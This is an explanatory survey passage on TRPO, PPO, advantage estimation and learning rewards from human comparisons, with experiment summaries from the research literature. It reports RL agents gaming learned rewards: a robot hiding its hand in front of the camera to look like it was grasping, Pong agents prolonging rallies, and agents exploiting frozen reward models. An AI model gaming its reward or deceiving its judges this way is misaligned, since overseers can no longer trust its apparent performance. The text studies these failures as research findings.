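$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4 \gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$L_\pi(\pi')$ is the surrogate's estimate of the new policy's return, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals the present return. So if we find a policy that makes the right-hand side larger, its true return must be higher than the present one. Repeating this gives a series of policies that never get worse.

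The guarantee is far too conservative to use. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, $C$ is about 39,600. Even in the most favourable case, the bound then doesn't guarantee an improvement from an update that shifts a 50–50 choice beyond about 50.25–49.75.

TRPO therefore departs from the theory. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$ on the divergence, because the researchers found it hard to choose a penalty weight that worked reliably. It limits the average divergence over the situations in the batch, since limiting the maximum would mean a separate constraint for every situation. It also uses estimated advantages, whereas the proof assumes exact ones. Each update approximately solves

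$$\max_\theta\ \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\rho_t(\theta)\, \hat{A}_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right] \le \delta$$

In the robot experiments $\delta$ was 0.01 nats, enough to turn a 50–50 choice into 57–43. Updates that large are no longer guaranteed to improve the policy, though TRPO usually did improve steadily. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proved a weaker guarantee for updates with an average-KL limit, which is that one update can reduce performance by at most an amount that depends on $\delta$.

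Solving the constrained problem is the complicated part. Ordinary gradient ascent limits how far the weights move, but the same distance in the weights may barely change the policy or may transform it. TRPO measures distance by KL divergence, which for small changes is approximately $\frac{1}{2} \Delta\theta^{\top} F \Delta\theta$. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, and it describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each pair of weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the surrogate, the best step under this approximation, as *Reinforcement Learning* derives it, is

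$$\Delta\theta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^{\top} F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g$$

The matrix has a row and a column for every weight. TRPO's policy for Hopper had 4,806 weights, so $F$ would have 23 million entries, and for its Atari policy, with 33,500 weights, more than a billion. The conjugate gradient method finds $F^{-1}g$ without building the matrix. Each step uses the product of $F$ with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Ten steps were enough. With all the data, they would take over 90% of the computation, but the researchers computed the products on a tenth of the data, which reduced the work to about that of one extra gradient.

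Because the formula is approximate, TRPO then computes the real surrogate and the real KL divergence for the proposed step, and shrinks the step until the surrogate improves and the divergence is within the limit. Without this check, some steps were so large that performance collapsed. An older method, the natural policy gradient, moves in the same direction but sets the step's length with a fixed coefficient. In the TRPO experiments, the older method did not learn to hop or walk forward, while TRPO learned both.

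Two years later, in the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues called TRPO "relatively complicated". They also considered it incompatible with networks that contain noise, such as dropout (which switches off random units during training), or that share parameters between the policy and the value function. Sharing parameters is presumably a problem because training the value function would also change the policy, outside TRPO's constraint. Dropout presumably disturbs the KL measurements, since the network's probabilities fluctuate even when its weights don't change. But dropout would also disturb PPO's probability ratios, so PPO's advantage is clearer on parameter sharing. Schulman and colleagues wanted an algorithm that was about as reliable as TRPO but used only ordinary gradients.

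### The clipped objective

PPO builds the limit into the objective:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. With the usual clip range, $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. There are four cases to consider when the ratio is outside these limits.

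| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Makes the action more likely |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Makes the action less likely |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the first row, a good action has already become 50% more likely. The minimum is the clipped term, which stays at 1.2 however much further the ratio rises, so the gradient is zero and this term stops raising the action's probability. In the last row, a bad action has already become half as likely, and the gradient is again zero.

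In the middle rows the policy has moved the wrong way, making a good action less likely or a bad one more likely. This can happen because all situations share the same weights, so an update that helps in one can do harm in another. Here the minimum is the unclipped term, whose gradient pushes the ratio back towards 1. If PPO used only the clipped term, the objective would be flat in these cases too (at 0.8 and −1.2), so there would be no gradient to correct the mistake.

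At the first step on a new batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so PPO's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient and clipping has no effect until later steps.

The limits apply to ratios, so they affect rare and common actions differently. If an action starts with a probability of 1%, the objective gives no incentive to raise it further once it reaches 1.2%. An action that starts above about 83% can't reach the upper limit, because its probability can't exceed 100%.

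PPO's clipped objective is a lower bound on the surrogate objective, since the minimum can't exceed the unclipped term. The PPO paper describes it as a lower bound on the policy's performance, but the surrogate can overestimate the true return, which is why TRPO's theory subtracted a penalty.

### The KL-penalty variant

The same paper offers a second version of PPO that keeps the penalty from TRPO's theory and adjusts its weight $\beta$ during training:

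$$L^{\mathrm{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\rho_t \hat{A}_t - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right]$$

No single $\beta$ suits all problems, or even all stages of one problem. The user therefore chooses a target divergence, and the algorithm measures the actual divergence $d$ after each round of training on a batch. If $d$ is more than 1.5 times the target, the algorithm doubles $\beta$ for the next batch, and if $d$ is less than the target divided by 1.5, it halves $\beta$. With a target of 0.01 nats, $\beta$ doubles when $d$ is above 0.015, halves when $d$ is below about 0.0067, and otherwise stays the same. Schulman and colleagues chose 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and reported that the results weren't very sensitive to them. The starting value of $\beta$ hardly matters, because the rule soon corrects it.

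The penalty version did somewhat worse than clipping in the original tests, and "PPO" now usually means the clipped version. The penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the one that collected the latest batch. RLHF uses a separate penalty for drifting from the reference model.

### Estimating the advantages

Both versions depend on the estimated advantages. Call the one-step estimate from the background section $\delta_t$, so that $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Estimates that count more steps of real reward are less biased but noisier. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined the estimates of every length in a weighted average, with a weight that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra step. The average simplifies to

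$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Each $\delta$ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the critic predicted. If $\lambda = 0$, only the first $\delta$ is used, which gives the one-step estimate. If $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later predictions cancel out, which leaves the full discounted return minus the baseline $V(s_t)$.

Suppose Hopper's push has a $\delta$ of +3 because the critic predicts a good flip from the position just after it. The flip goes less well than predicted, the next two steps have $\delta$s of −1 and −0.5, and the episode ends. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the push's estimated advantage is 3 if $\lambda = 0$ and about 1.5 if $\lambda = 1$. If $\lambda = 0.95$, it is 3 − 0.94 − 0.44, or about 1.6. At that setting, the weight on later $\delta$s halves about every 11 steps.

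The parameters $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ look alike in the formula but cause different errors. In this work, Schulman and colleagues wanted to maximise the undiscounted total reward, so a $\gamma$ below 1 distorts the gradient even if the critic is perfect. A $\lambda$ below 1 distorts it only when the critic is wrong. Potential shaping explains why. It moves rewards earlier or later without changing which policies are best, and the $\delta$s are rewards shaped in this way, with the critic as the potential. If the critic were perfect, an action's whole expected effect would appear in its own $\delta$ and the later ones would add only noise, so giving them less weight through $\lambda$ would not distort the gradient.

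In their tests, intermediate values of $\lambda$ usually worked best. A simulated biped learned to run fastest with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99, after the equivalent of nearly six days of practice. The one-step estimate was too biased to work well. In learning to get up from the floor, though, a $\lambda$ of 0.96 was no better than 1.

PPO often runs the policy for only $T$ steps at a time, far fewer than an episode, so it cuts the sum off at the end of the data. The last term is $(\gamma\lambda)^{T-t-1} \delta_{T-1}$. (The PPO paper prints the exponent as $T-t+1$, a slip.)

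### The full algorithm

The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and a target $V_t^{\text{targ}}$, usually the old prediction plus the estimated advantage. PPO can also add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices:

$$S[\pi](s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

A 50–50 choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 90–10 choice has 0.33. The entropy bonus keeps the policy trying different actions. Without it, a Hopper that has settled on one mediocre push might never try the others often enough to learn that they are better. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026), entropy terms also smooth the objective and make training less likely to end at a poor policy that always takes the same action.

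The combined objective is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[L_t^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1 \left(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right]$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights that the user chooses. If the policy and the critic are separate networks, $c_1$ hardly matters, since the policy's weights don't appear in the critic's loss. PPO's inventors kept the networks separate and left out the entropy bonus when they compared objectives on simulated robots.

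One round of PPO goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy in $N$ copies of the environment for $T$ steps each. Record every situation, action and reward, and the probability that the policy gave to each action.
2. Use the current critic to compute each $\delta_t$, and from these the advantages $\hat{A}_t$ and the critic's targets. Keep them fixed for the rest of the round.
3. Shuffle the $NT$ steps and divide them into minibatches.
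4. For each minibatch, compute the probability ratios under the latest weights and take one gradient step on the combined objective, usually with the optimiser Adam.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the algorithm has gone through the data $K$ times.
6. Discard the data and start again from step 1 with the updated policy.

For example, 8 copies running for 250 steps each produce 2,000 steps of experience. With minibatches of 100 and 10 passes over the data, a round makes 200 gradient steps, whereas REINFORCE would make one. It is important to compute the advantages before training the critic on the same data, because if the critic already fit the batch perfectly, every $\delta$ would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

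### What the theory guarantees

Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio past the limit, but doesn't stop the ratio from passing it. A single gradient step can overshoot, because the objective doesn't limit the step's size. Once a good action's ratio has passed 1.2, its gradient is zero, so it doesn't pull the ratio back. Gradients from other situations still change the shared weights and may push the ratio further. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, conclude that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region and that the policy can end up arbitrarily far outside the clip range. Researchers have measured ratios well beyond the limits.

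Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, suggest an objective that does pull the ratio back. They replace each clipped term with

$$\rho_t \hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\epsilon} (\rho_t - 1)^2$$

For an advantage of +1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, this objective is largest when the probability ratio is 1.2. At a ratio of 1.5, its slope is −1.5, whereas the slope of PPO's objective is zero.

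The policy as a whole may move far from the old one even if the ratio of a sampled action stays within the limits. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the batch contains only the first. An update could leave the first at 50%, raise the second to almost 50% and cut the third to one in a million. The sampled action's ratio is still 1, but the KL divergence is 2.9 nats, nearly 300 times TRPO's limit, and it grows without bound as the third probability approaches zero. Xie and colleagues cite a proof by Wang and colleagues that this can happen whenever there are at least three actions, and also with the bell-curve policies common in robotics.

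They add that this case is extreme because it involves a single data point. Over a large batch, half the average distance of the ratios from 1 approximates the share of probability that has moved between actions. If all the ratios stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, that share would be at most 10% on average. Clipping can therefore limit the policy's movement when the batch is large, but only to the extent that the ratios stay within the limits.

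A more favourable result comes from Tan and colleagues, who note that clipped PPO fits into mirror learning, a framework that Kuba and colleagues published in 2022, and so inherits guarantees that performance never falls and that the policy converges to an optimal one. The first guarantee follows from Kakade and Langford's identity. Under the old policy, advantages average zero in every situation, so the clipped objective starts at zero everywhere. An update that maximises the objective separately in each situation can't take it below zero in any of them. The objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so the new policy's average advantage, which is the average of the unclipped term, is also at least zero in every situation. Its return therefore can't be lower than the old policy's.

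This argument requires exact advantages for every action in every situation, a policy whose probabilities in one situation can change without changing those in any other, and an update that finds the exact maximum. PPO with a neural network has only noisy estimates of the advantages for the actions it sampled, weights shared across all situations, and a limited number of gradient steps. The proof also holds however far the new policy is from the old one, so it can't explain why limiting the size of updates helps in practice.

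## Experiments with games and simulated robots

The experiments in this section, none of which used PPO, tested whether an agent could learn a task from human judgements and how many judgements it needed. Before 2017, researchers mostly tried this on small problems, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill, with simple models that weighed a list of features. Christiano and colleagues then got the approach to work on Atari games and simulated robots by using neural networks for both the policy and the reward.

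### Small experiments before 2017

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people train an agent by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval while watching it act. A linear model learned to predict the trainer's response to each action, and the agent took whichever action had the highest predicted approval. The system, called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), did not add up future rewards, because an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects before pressing a key.

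Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and 19 trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task couldn't program. Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of real training. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared 66 lines on average, while algorithms that learned from the game's own reward cleared five or almost none. The best of those algorithms eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. On Mountain Car, each action lasted about 150 milliseconds, too short for a person to respond to each one, so TAMER spread the feedback from each key press over the actions of the previous 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

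TAMER's linear model depended on the features its designers supplied, and the agent learned only while somebody watched and pressed keys. Such constant supervision is practical for a few games of Tetris, but not for a task that takes thousands of hours of play.

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag used comparisons instead of key presses. They were interested in swarms of robots, where an expert can recognise good behaviour in the swarm but can't demonstrate it or say what each robot should earn. In their 2011 method, the robot completes a run and the expert says whether it was better than the best run so far. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, added a way to choose which run to show next. They described a run by a list $u$ of the fraction of time the robot spent in each of several typical states, and scored it as a weighted sum, $w \cdot u$. Many sets of weights $w$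 are consistent with a handful of answers. Ideally, the robot would show the expert the run with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max(w \cdot u,\ w \cdot u_{\text{best}})\right]$$

where the average is over all the weights that fit the answers so far. (APRIL approximates this average, which is too expensive to compute.) Suppose that two sets of weights are equally plausible and that the best run so far scores 5 under both. A cautious run that scores 5.5 under both has a value of 5.5. A bold run that scores 9 under one and 1 under the other has a value of (9 + 5)/2 = 7, because if the expert dislikes it, the robot still has its earlier best run. So the robot shows the bold run.

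APRIL was tested on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy chooses each month's drug dose. After about 15 comparisons, it matched an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that started from an expert demonstration. No person judged any of these runs. In the cancer task, a program chose the run that ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. *Programming by Feedback* (Schoenauer, Akrour and colleagues, 2014) extended the approach to allow for users who make mistakes.

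In APRIL, a clustering algorithm derived the features from the robot's sensor readings, although Christiano and colleagues later described the features in this line of work as hand-coded. A more serious limitation was that the expert had to judge complete runs, because one judgement of a long run doesn't show which part of it was good. Akrour and colleagues suggested that future work learn from fragments of runs.

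In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* did use fragments. The judge compared two short clips that began in the same situation and picked the one closer to the desired behaviour. The method kept a large sample of policies that would explain the answers so far and used the most probable one, without a reward model. The judge was again a program, which compared each clip with what a hand-designed target policy would have done. The policies chose actions by weighing given features of the situation, and the method needed a simulator that could start from any chosen situation.

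Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) argued in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* that many real tasks have no natural numerical reward, so researchers invent arbitrary numbers for their algorithms to use. Their own algorithm ranks the possible actions in each situation. In a version they had published a year earlier, the computer tried each action, followed the current policy to the end of the episode, and ranked the actions by their outcomes. Wilson and colleagues pointed out that this method involves no human expert and requires a known reward function.

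### The 2017 method

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected comparisons and trained the reward model in three processes that ran at the same time, so the agent never had to wait for a person. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed the agent's initial random policy. The rate of comparisons then fell, reaching half its original level after two million steps. This schedule gave the reward model a reasonable start and left some comparisons for situations that the agent reached only later. On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, to give enough weight to recent play.

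The researchers chose clips of one to two seconds after looking at how long people took to judge clips of different lengths. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand the situation. Above a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length, and the researchers used the shortest clips for which this was true. Short clips saved a lot of time compared with the whole runs used in Akrour's experiments. The researchers used about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour but less than 10 times as much human time.

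The reward was the average of three neural networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The program also used these networks to choose which pairs of clips to show people. For each pair that a person would see, it drew ten candidates, had each network predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the networks put the chance that a person would prefer the first clip at 90%, 50% and 10%, the pair was a good candidate. If all three predicted 50%, it wasn't, even though the person's answer was just as hard to predict.

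The reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula with one change. Under the plain formula, people almost never choose the worse clip when the gap in reward is large, but real people sometimes misread a clip or press the wrong key. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. This changes a predicted probability $P$ to $0.9P + 0.05$, so 0.73 becomes 0.71. The change matters more for large gaps. If the person picks a clip that the model scored 5 points lower, the loss is 5.0 under the plain formula and 2.9 under the modified one. The loss from one wrong answer never exceeds 3.0, however wide the gap, so a few slips don't distort the reward model much.

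A reward that changes during training makes the policy harder to optimise. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because others had already used them successfully with changing rewards. They used TRPO for the simulated robots and A2C for the Atari games. They kept the usual settings, except that they added an entropy bonus to TRPO. TRPO's small updates normally keep the policy exploring, but they may not be enough when the reward changes.

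The researchers also had to hide clues about the goal from the agent. They blacked out the score displayed in Atari games. In the standard Hopper task, the episode ends when the robot falls, so the agent can learn that falling matters without any comparisons. The researchers replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the comparisons.

### Results with people and with a synthetic judge

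Most of the tasks had a known reward, which the researchers hid from agents learning from comparisons but used to measure their performance. They compared training on human choices between clips, on the choices of a synthetic judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward itself.

The human judges were contractors, who took three to five seconds per comparison. On Hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further to the right and to use its height only as a tiebreaker. They were also told to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. This amounts to asking them to judge by summed reward, the assumption that Knox and colleagues later questioned. With instructions this specific, the experiments show that the method can recover a goal the researchers had already put into words, but they are weaker evidence that it can discover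 what people want.

On eight robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, though progress was less steady. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful as a synthetic one and equally useful. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers think the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

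The Atari games were harder. With a synthetic judge, agents playing BeamRider and Pong did nearly as well after 3,300 comparisons as agents trained on the true score. Agents got near that level more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never did on Breakout and Space Invaders. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons usually did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 synthetic ones. On Q\*bert, the agent with human judges never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of that game are confusing.

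Human judges did better than the synthetic one on two tasks. They were told to prefer clips in which Ant, a four-legged robot, was standing upright, which turned out to help it learn to walk. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so the true score gives it almost nothing to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their judgements outperformed the one trained on the true score.

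Each result with human judges came from a single run, while the results with synthetic judges were averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on the Atari games. Small differences between the two could therefore easily be due to chance, but the failure on Q\*bert and the gain on Enduro were large. One of the researchers, rather than a contractor, judged two of the robot tasks.

The researchers then taught three behaviours that had no programmed reward, judging the clips themselves. One was the Hopper backflip. In the second, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons in under an hour. In the third, an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. Because these behaviours had no true score, the evidence for them is a set of videos.

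An Atari run cost about 25 dollars in computing. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that there was little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further, since the computing already cost nearly as much as the labour. This holds for clips that an untrained person can judge in a few seconds, but it wouldn't hold for work that takes an expert an hour to check.

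OpenAI also described a failure in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera. This looked like grasping to the person judging the clips. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The failure is a real example of the hidden-information problem that Lang and colleagues later analysed, and it was easy to fix because the team could see what was wrong and change the view.

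### Which parts mattered

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time, using a synthetic judge.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training made the agents perform much worse. A reward model trained only on early play learns only part of the true reward, and an agent that maximises this part can behave bizarrely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going endlessly. Comparisons collected later would include such rallies, so the reward model could learn that they bring no reward.

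The researchers also tried single-frame clips in the simulated robot tasks, and these were much less informative. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame.

Another test replaced the comparisons with exact scores by training the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip. On the robots, comparisons worked much better, even though a score contains more information than a choice. This is probably because the robots' rewards vary enormously in size, so much of the network's training goes towards getting the scale right. On Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. The usual argument for comparisons is that people find them easier to give consistently, but the robot results show that they can also be better training data even when the scores contain no errors.

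Choosing pairs by disagreement was less successful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. The researchers called the method a crude approximation and thought it would be better to estimate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour and colleagues had tried to do.

### Adding demonstrations

An agent that starts by playing randomly may never do anything worth preferring. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to complete a long series of moves before scoring, so almost all early clips are equally bad. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore first trained the agent to imitate an expert player's demonstrations, then improved it using up to 6,800 comparisons per game. They tested this on nine games, mostly with a synthetic judge.

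Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The agents were better than the human expert at Pong and Enduro, but the expert was not good at either and lost at Pong by an average of eight points.

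Ibarz and colleagues used a different optimiser, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest value. DQN reuses stored experience, and the stored rewards could become outdated when the reward model changed, so they recalculated the rewards with the latest model each time the agent reused a step. The table compares approximate scores for DQN and the 2017 policy gradient method, both without demonstrations.

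| Game | A2C, 5,500 comparisons | DQN, 6,800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

Learning from comparisons works with both optimisers, but the scores on a given game can depend heavily on which one the researchers use. A poor score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the reward model is poor.

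An agent can also score well when its reward model predicts choices poorly. In Enduro, the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible. The game awards points continuously for speed, so the synthetic judge often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because it scored a single point more, and the reward model never learned to predict these choices. It did learn that crashes are bad, which was enough for the agent to play well.

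Because the synthetic judge never made mistakes, it gave the same answer when two clips earned 10 and 11 points as when they earned 10 and 100. Ibarz and colleagues think this weakness partly explains why their Seaquest agents kept shooting enemies and never learned to bring divers to the surface, which is worth far more points.

### When human judges made things worse

Christiano and colleagues had found that people could improve on the true reward by encouraging useful behaviour. But in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, human judges did better than the synthetic judge only in BeamRider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

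In Montezuma's Revenge, which has no penalty for dying, the judge marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes benefit from missing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. This trapped the agent in what the researchers call "reward pits", where it repeated the same fruitless movements.

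Like the judges in 2017, these judges were told to consider only the outcome visible in the clip, but they evidently brought in their own ideas about good play. That seems to help when the agent has to make progress to collect the extra reward. In Enduro, an agent that keeps gaining on other cars will eventually pass them, but in Montezuma's Revenge an agent can avoid death forever by standing still.

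Simple mistakes by the human judges explain less. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were wrong according to the game's score. When the researchers made the synthetic judge err at similar rates, performance barely dropped in most games, but it did drop in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the end of a successful run, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, even though the new agent had a finished reward model from the start, and the results were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its real score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

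The original agent had trained with the same reward model while the model was still learning. Whenever the agent began to exploit an error, clips of the behaviour soon reached the judge, who marked them down. The finished model had therefore been corrected only on behaviour that the original agent had tried, and a new agent could find other errors. Even with continued feedback, scores sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, but the researchers saw lasting exploitation only with frozen models. This result and the endless rallies in Pong are strong evidence that a reward model needs fresh comparisons as the policy changes, at least when the policy can move far from the behaviour that people have judged.

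### Choosing questions, and training real robots

Experiments have given mixed results on whether choosing questions carefully helps. Wilson and colleagues found a large benefit on Mountain Car, where 50 chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones, but little difference on two of their four tasks. Ibarz and colleagues tried choosing questions with the 2017 ensemble, found it no better than random choice, and dropped it because it slowed down training.

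Part of the explanation may be that the two studies chose random questions differently. Wilson's random questions compared policies drawn without regard to earlier answers, and many of these policies behaved almost identically. In the Atari experiments, random clips came from the current policy, which earlier answers had already improved, so even random questions were about relevant behaviour. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) still listed the choice of questions as an important open problem.

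Methods that train agents from direct approval, as TAMER does, also continued to develop. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal taught a physical robot several behaviours using the same algorithm for each. Zhang and colleagues describe a later version, Deep TAMER, which replaced the linear model with a deep network. Its agent learned to play better than the people who had trained it.

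The survey also reports that people giving this kind of feedback tend to praise an action when it is better than what the agent usually does, and stop once it becomes routine. TAMER treats the feedback as a fixed property of the action, so it can misinterpret the lack of praise. COACH, an algorithm from 2017, instead treats the feedback as an advantage, which should shrink towards zero as the policy improves. Comparisons largely avoid the problem, because a judge can say which of two clips is better without deciding how much to expect of the agent.

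Direct approval still has an advantage on physical robots, because it can teach a simple behaviour in minutes. The 2017 method needed little human time but a lot of practice. The backflip took 70 hours of simulated practice, which was feasible only because the simulator ran much faster than real time. A physical robot would have to practise for the full 70 hours, with repeated falls.

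## Benchmark tests of PPO and of what makes it work

PPO's inventors tested it on simulated robots and Atari games with programmed rewards. It did well, and within three years it was probably the most widely used algorithm of its type. Researchers who later examined its components found that much of its lead over TRPO came from details of the code, not from clipping.

### The 2017 tests

Schulman and colleagues first compared different objectives on seven robot tasks, including Hopper and Half-Cheetah. They trained each version for a million steps per task, with three random seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers in a run, such as the network's starting weights. They rescaled the final scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, then averaged each version's scores over its 21 runs.

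| Objective | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | None | −0.39 |
| Clipping | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

The −0.39 comes mainly from Half-Cheetah, where training without a limit ended far below the random policy. If the other six tasks averaged 0.5, Half-Cheetah must have scored about −5.7. So the test shows that having some limit prevents a very low score on one task, but we can tell little about the other six from the average.

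Clipping's lead over the KL penalties is much smaller. The best clip range scored 0.08 higher than the best penalty, which is less than the 0.12 gap between the best and worst clip ranges. The adaptive penalty scored barely higher than a fixed one, although it was designed to avoid relying on a single fixed weight.

Three seeds are enough to reveal a collapse like Half-Cheetah's, but not a modest difference on a single task. For the later paper *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues trained at least 80 PPO agents on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. The average score was 3,292, with a 95% interval of 3,157 to 3,426, which implies that single runs had a standard deviation of at least about 600 points. The difference between two three-run averages would then have a standard error of about 500 points, which is as large as PPO's lead over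 TRPO on Walker2d in their experiment.

Schulman and colleagues then compared PPO with TRPO, A2C and three other methods on the seven robot tasks, and PPO did best on almost all of them. They had chosen PPO's clip range using the same tasks, though they had tuned the other methods too. As a demonstration, they trained a humanoid robot to run towards a moving target and get up off the ground while it was pelted with cubes.

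"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared PPO with A2C and ACER, an actor-critic method that also learns from stored experience, by running each algorithm three times on each of 49 Atari games. PPO seems to have learned fastest, because it did best on 30 games by average reward over the whole of training, a measure that favours fast learners. ACER did best on 18 and A2C on one. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER did best on 28 games, PPO on 19 and A2C on one, with one tie.

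Even these counts are only weak evidence of a difference between PPO and ACER. If each were equally likely to win any game, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 19 would happen about one time in four, and one at least as uneven as 30 to 18 about one time in nine. A2C's single win is too poor a result to explain by chance.

### How PPO spread

Schulman and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could handle large models and parallel computing, used data efficiently, and worked on a variety of problems without retuning. They criticised TRPO for its complexity, deep Q-learning for failing on many simple problems, and plain policy gradients for wasting data. They wrote that PPO needed only a few lines of changes to ordinary policy gradient code.

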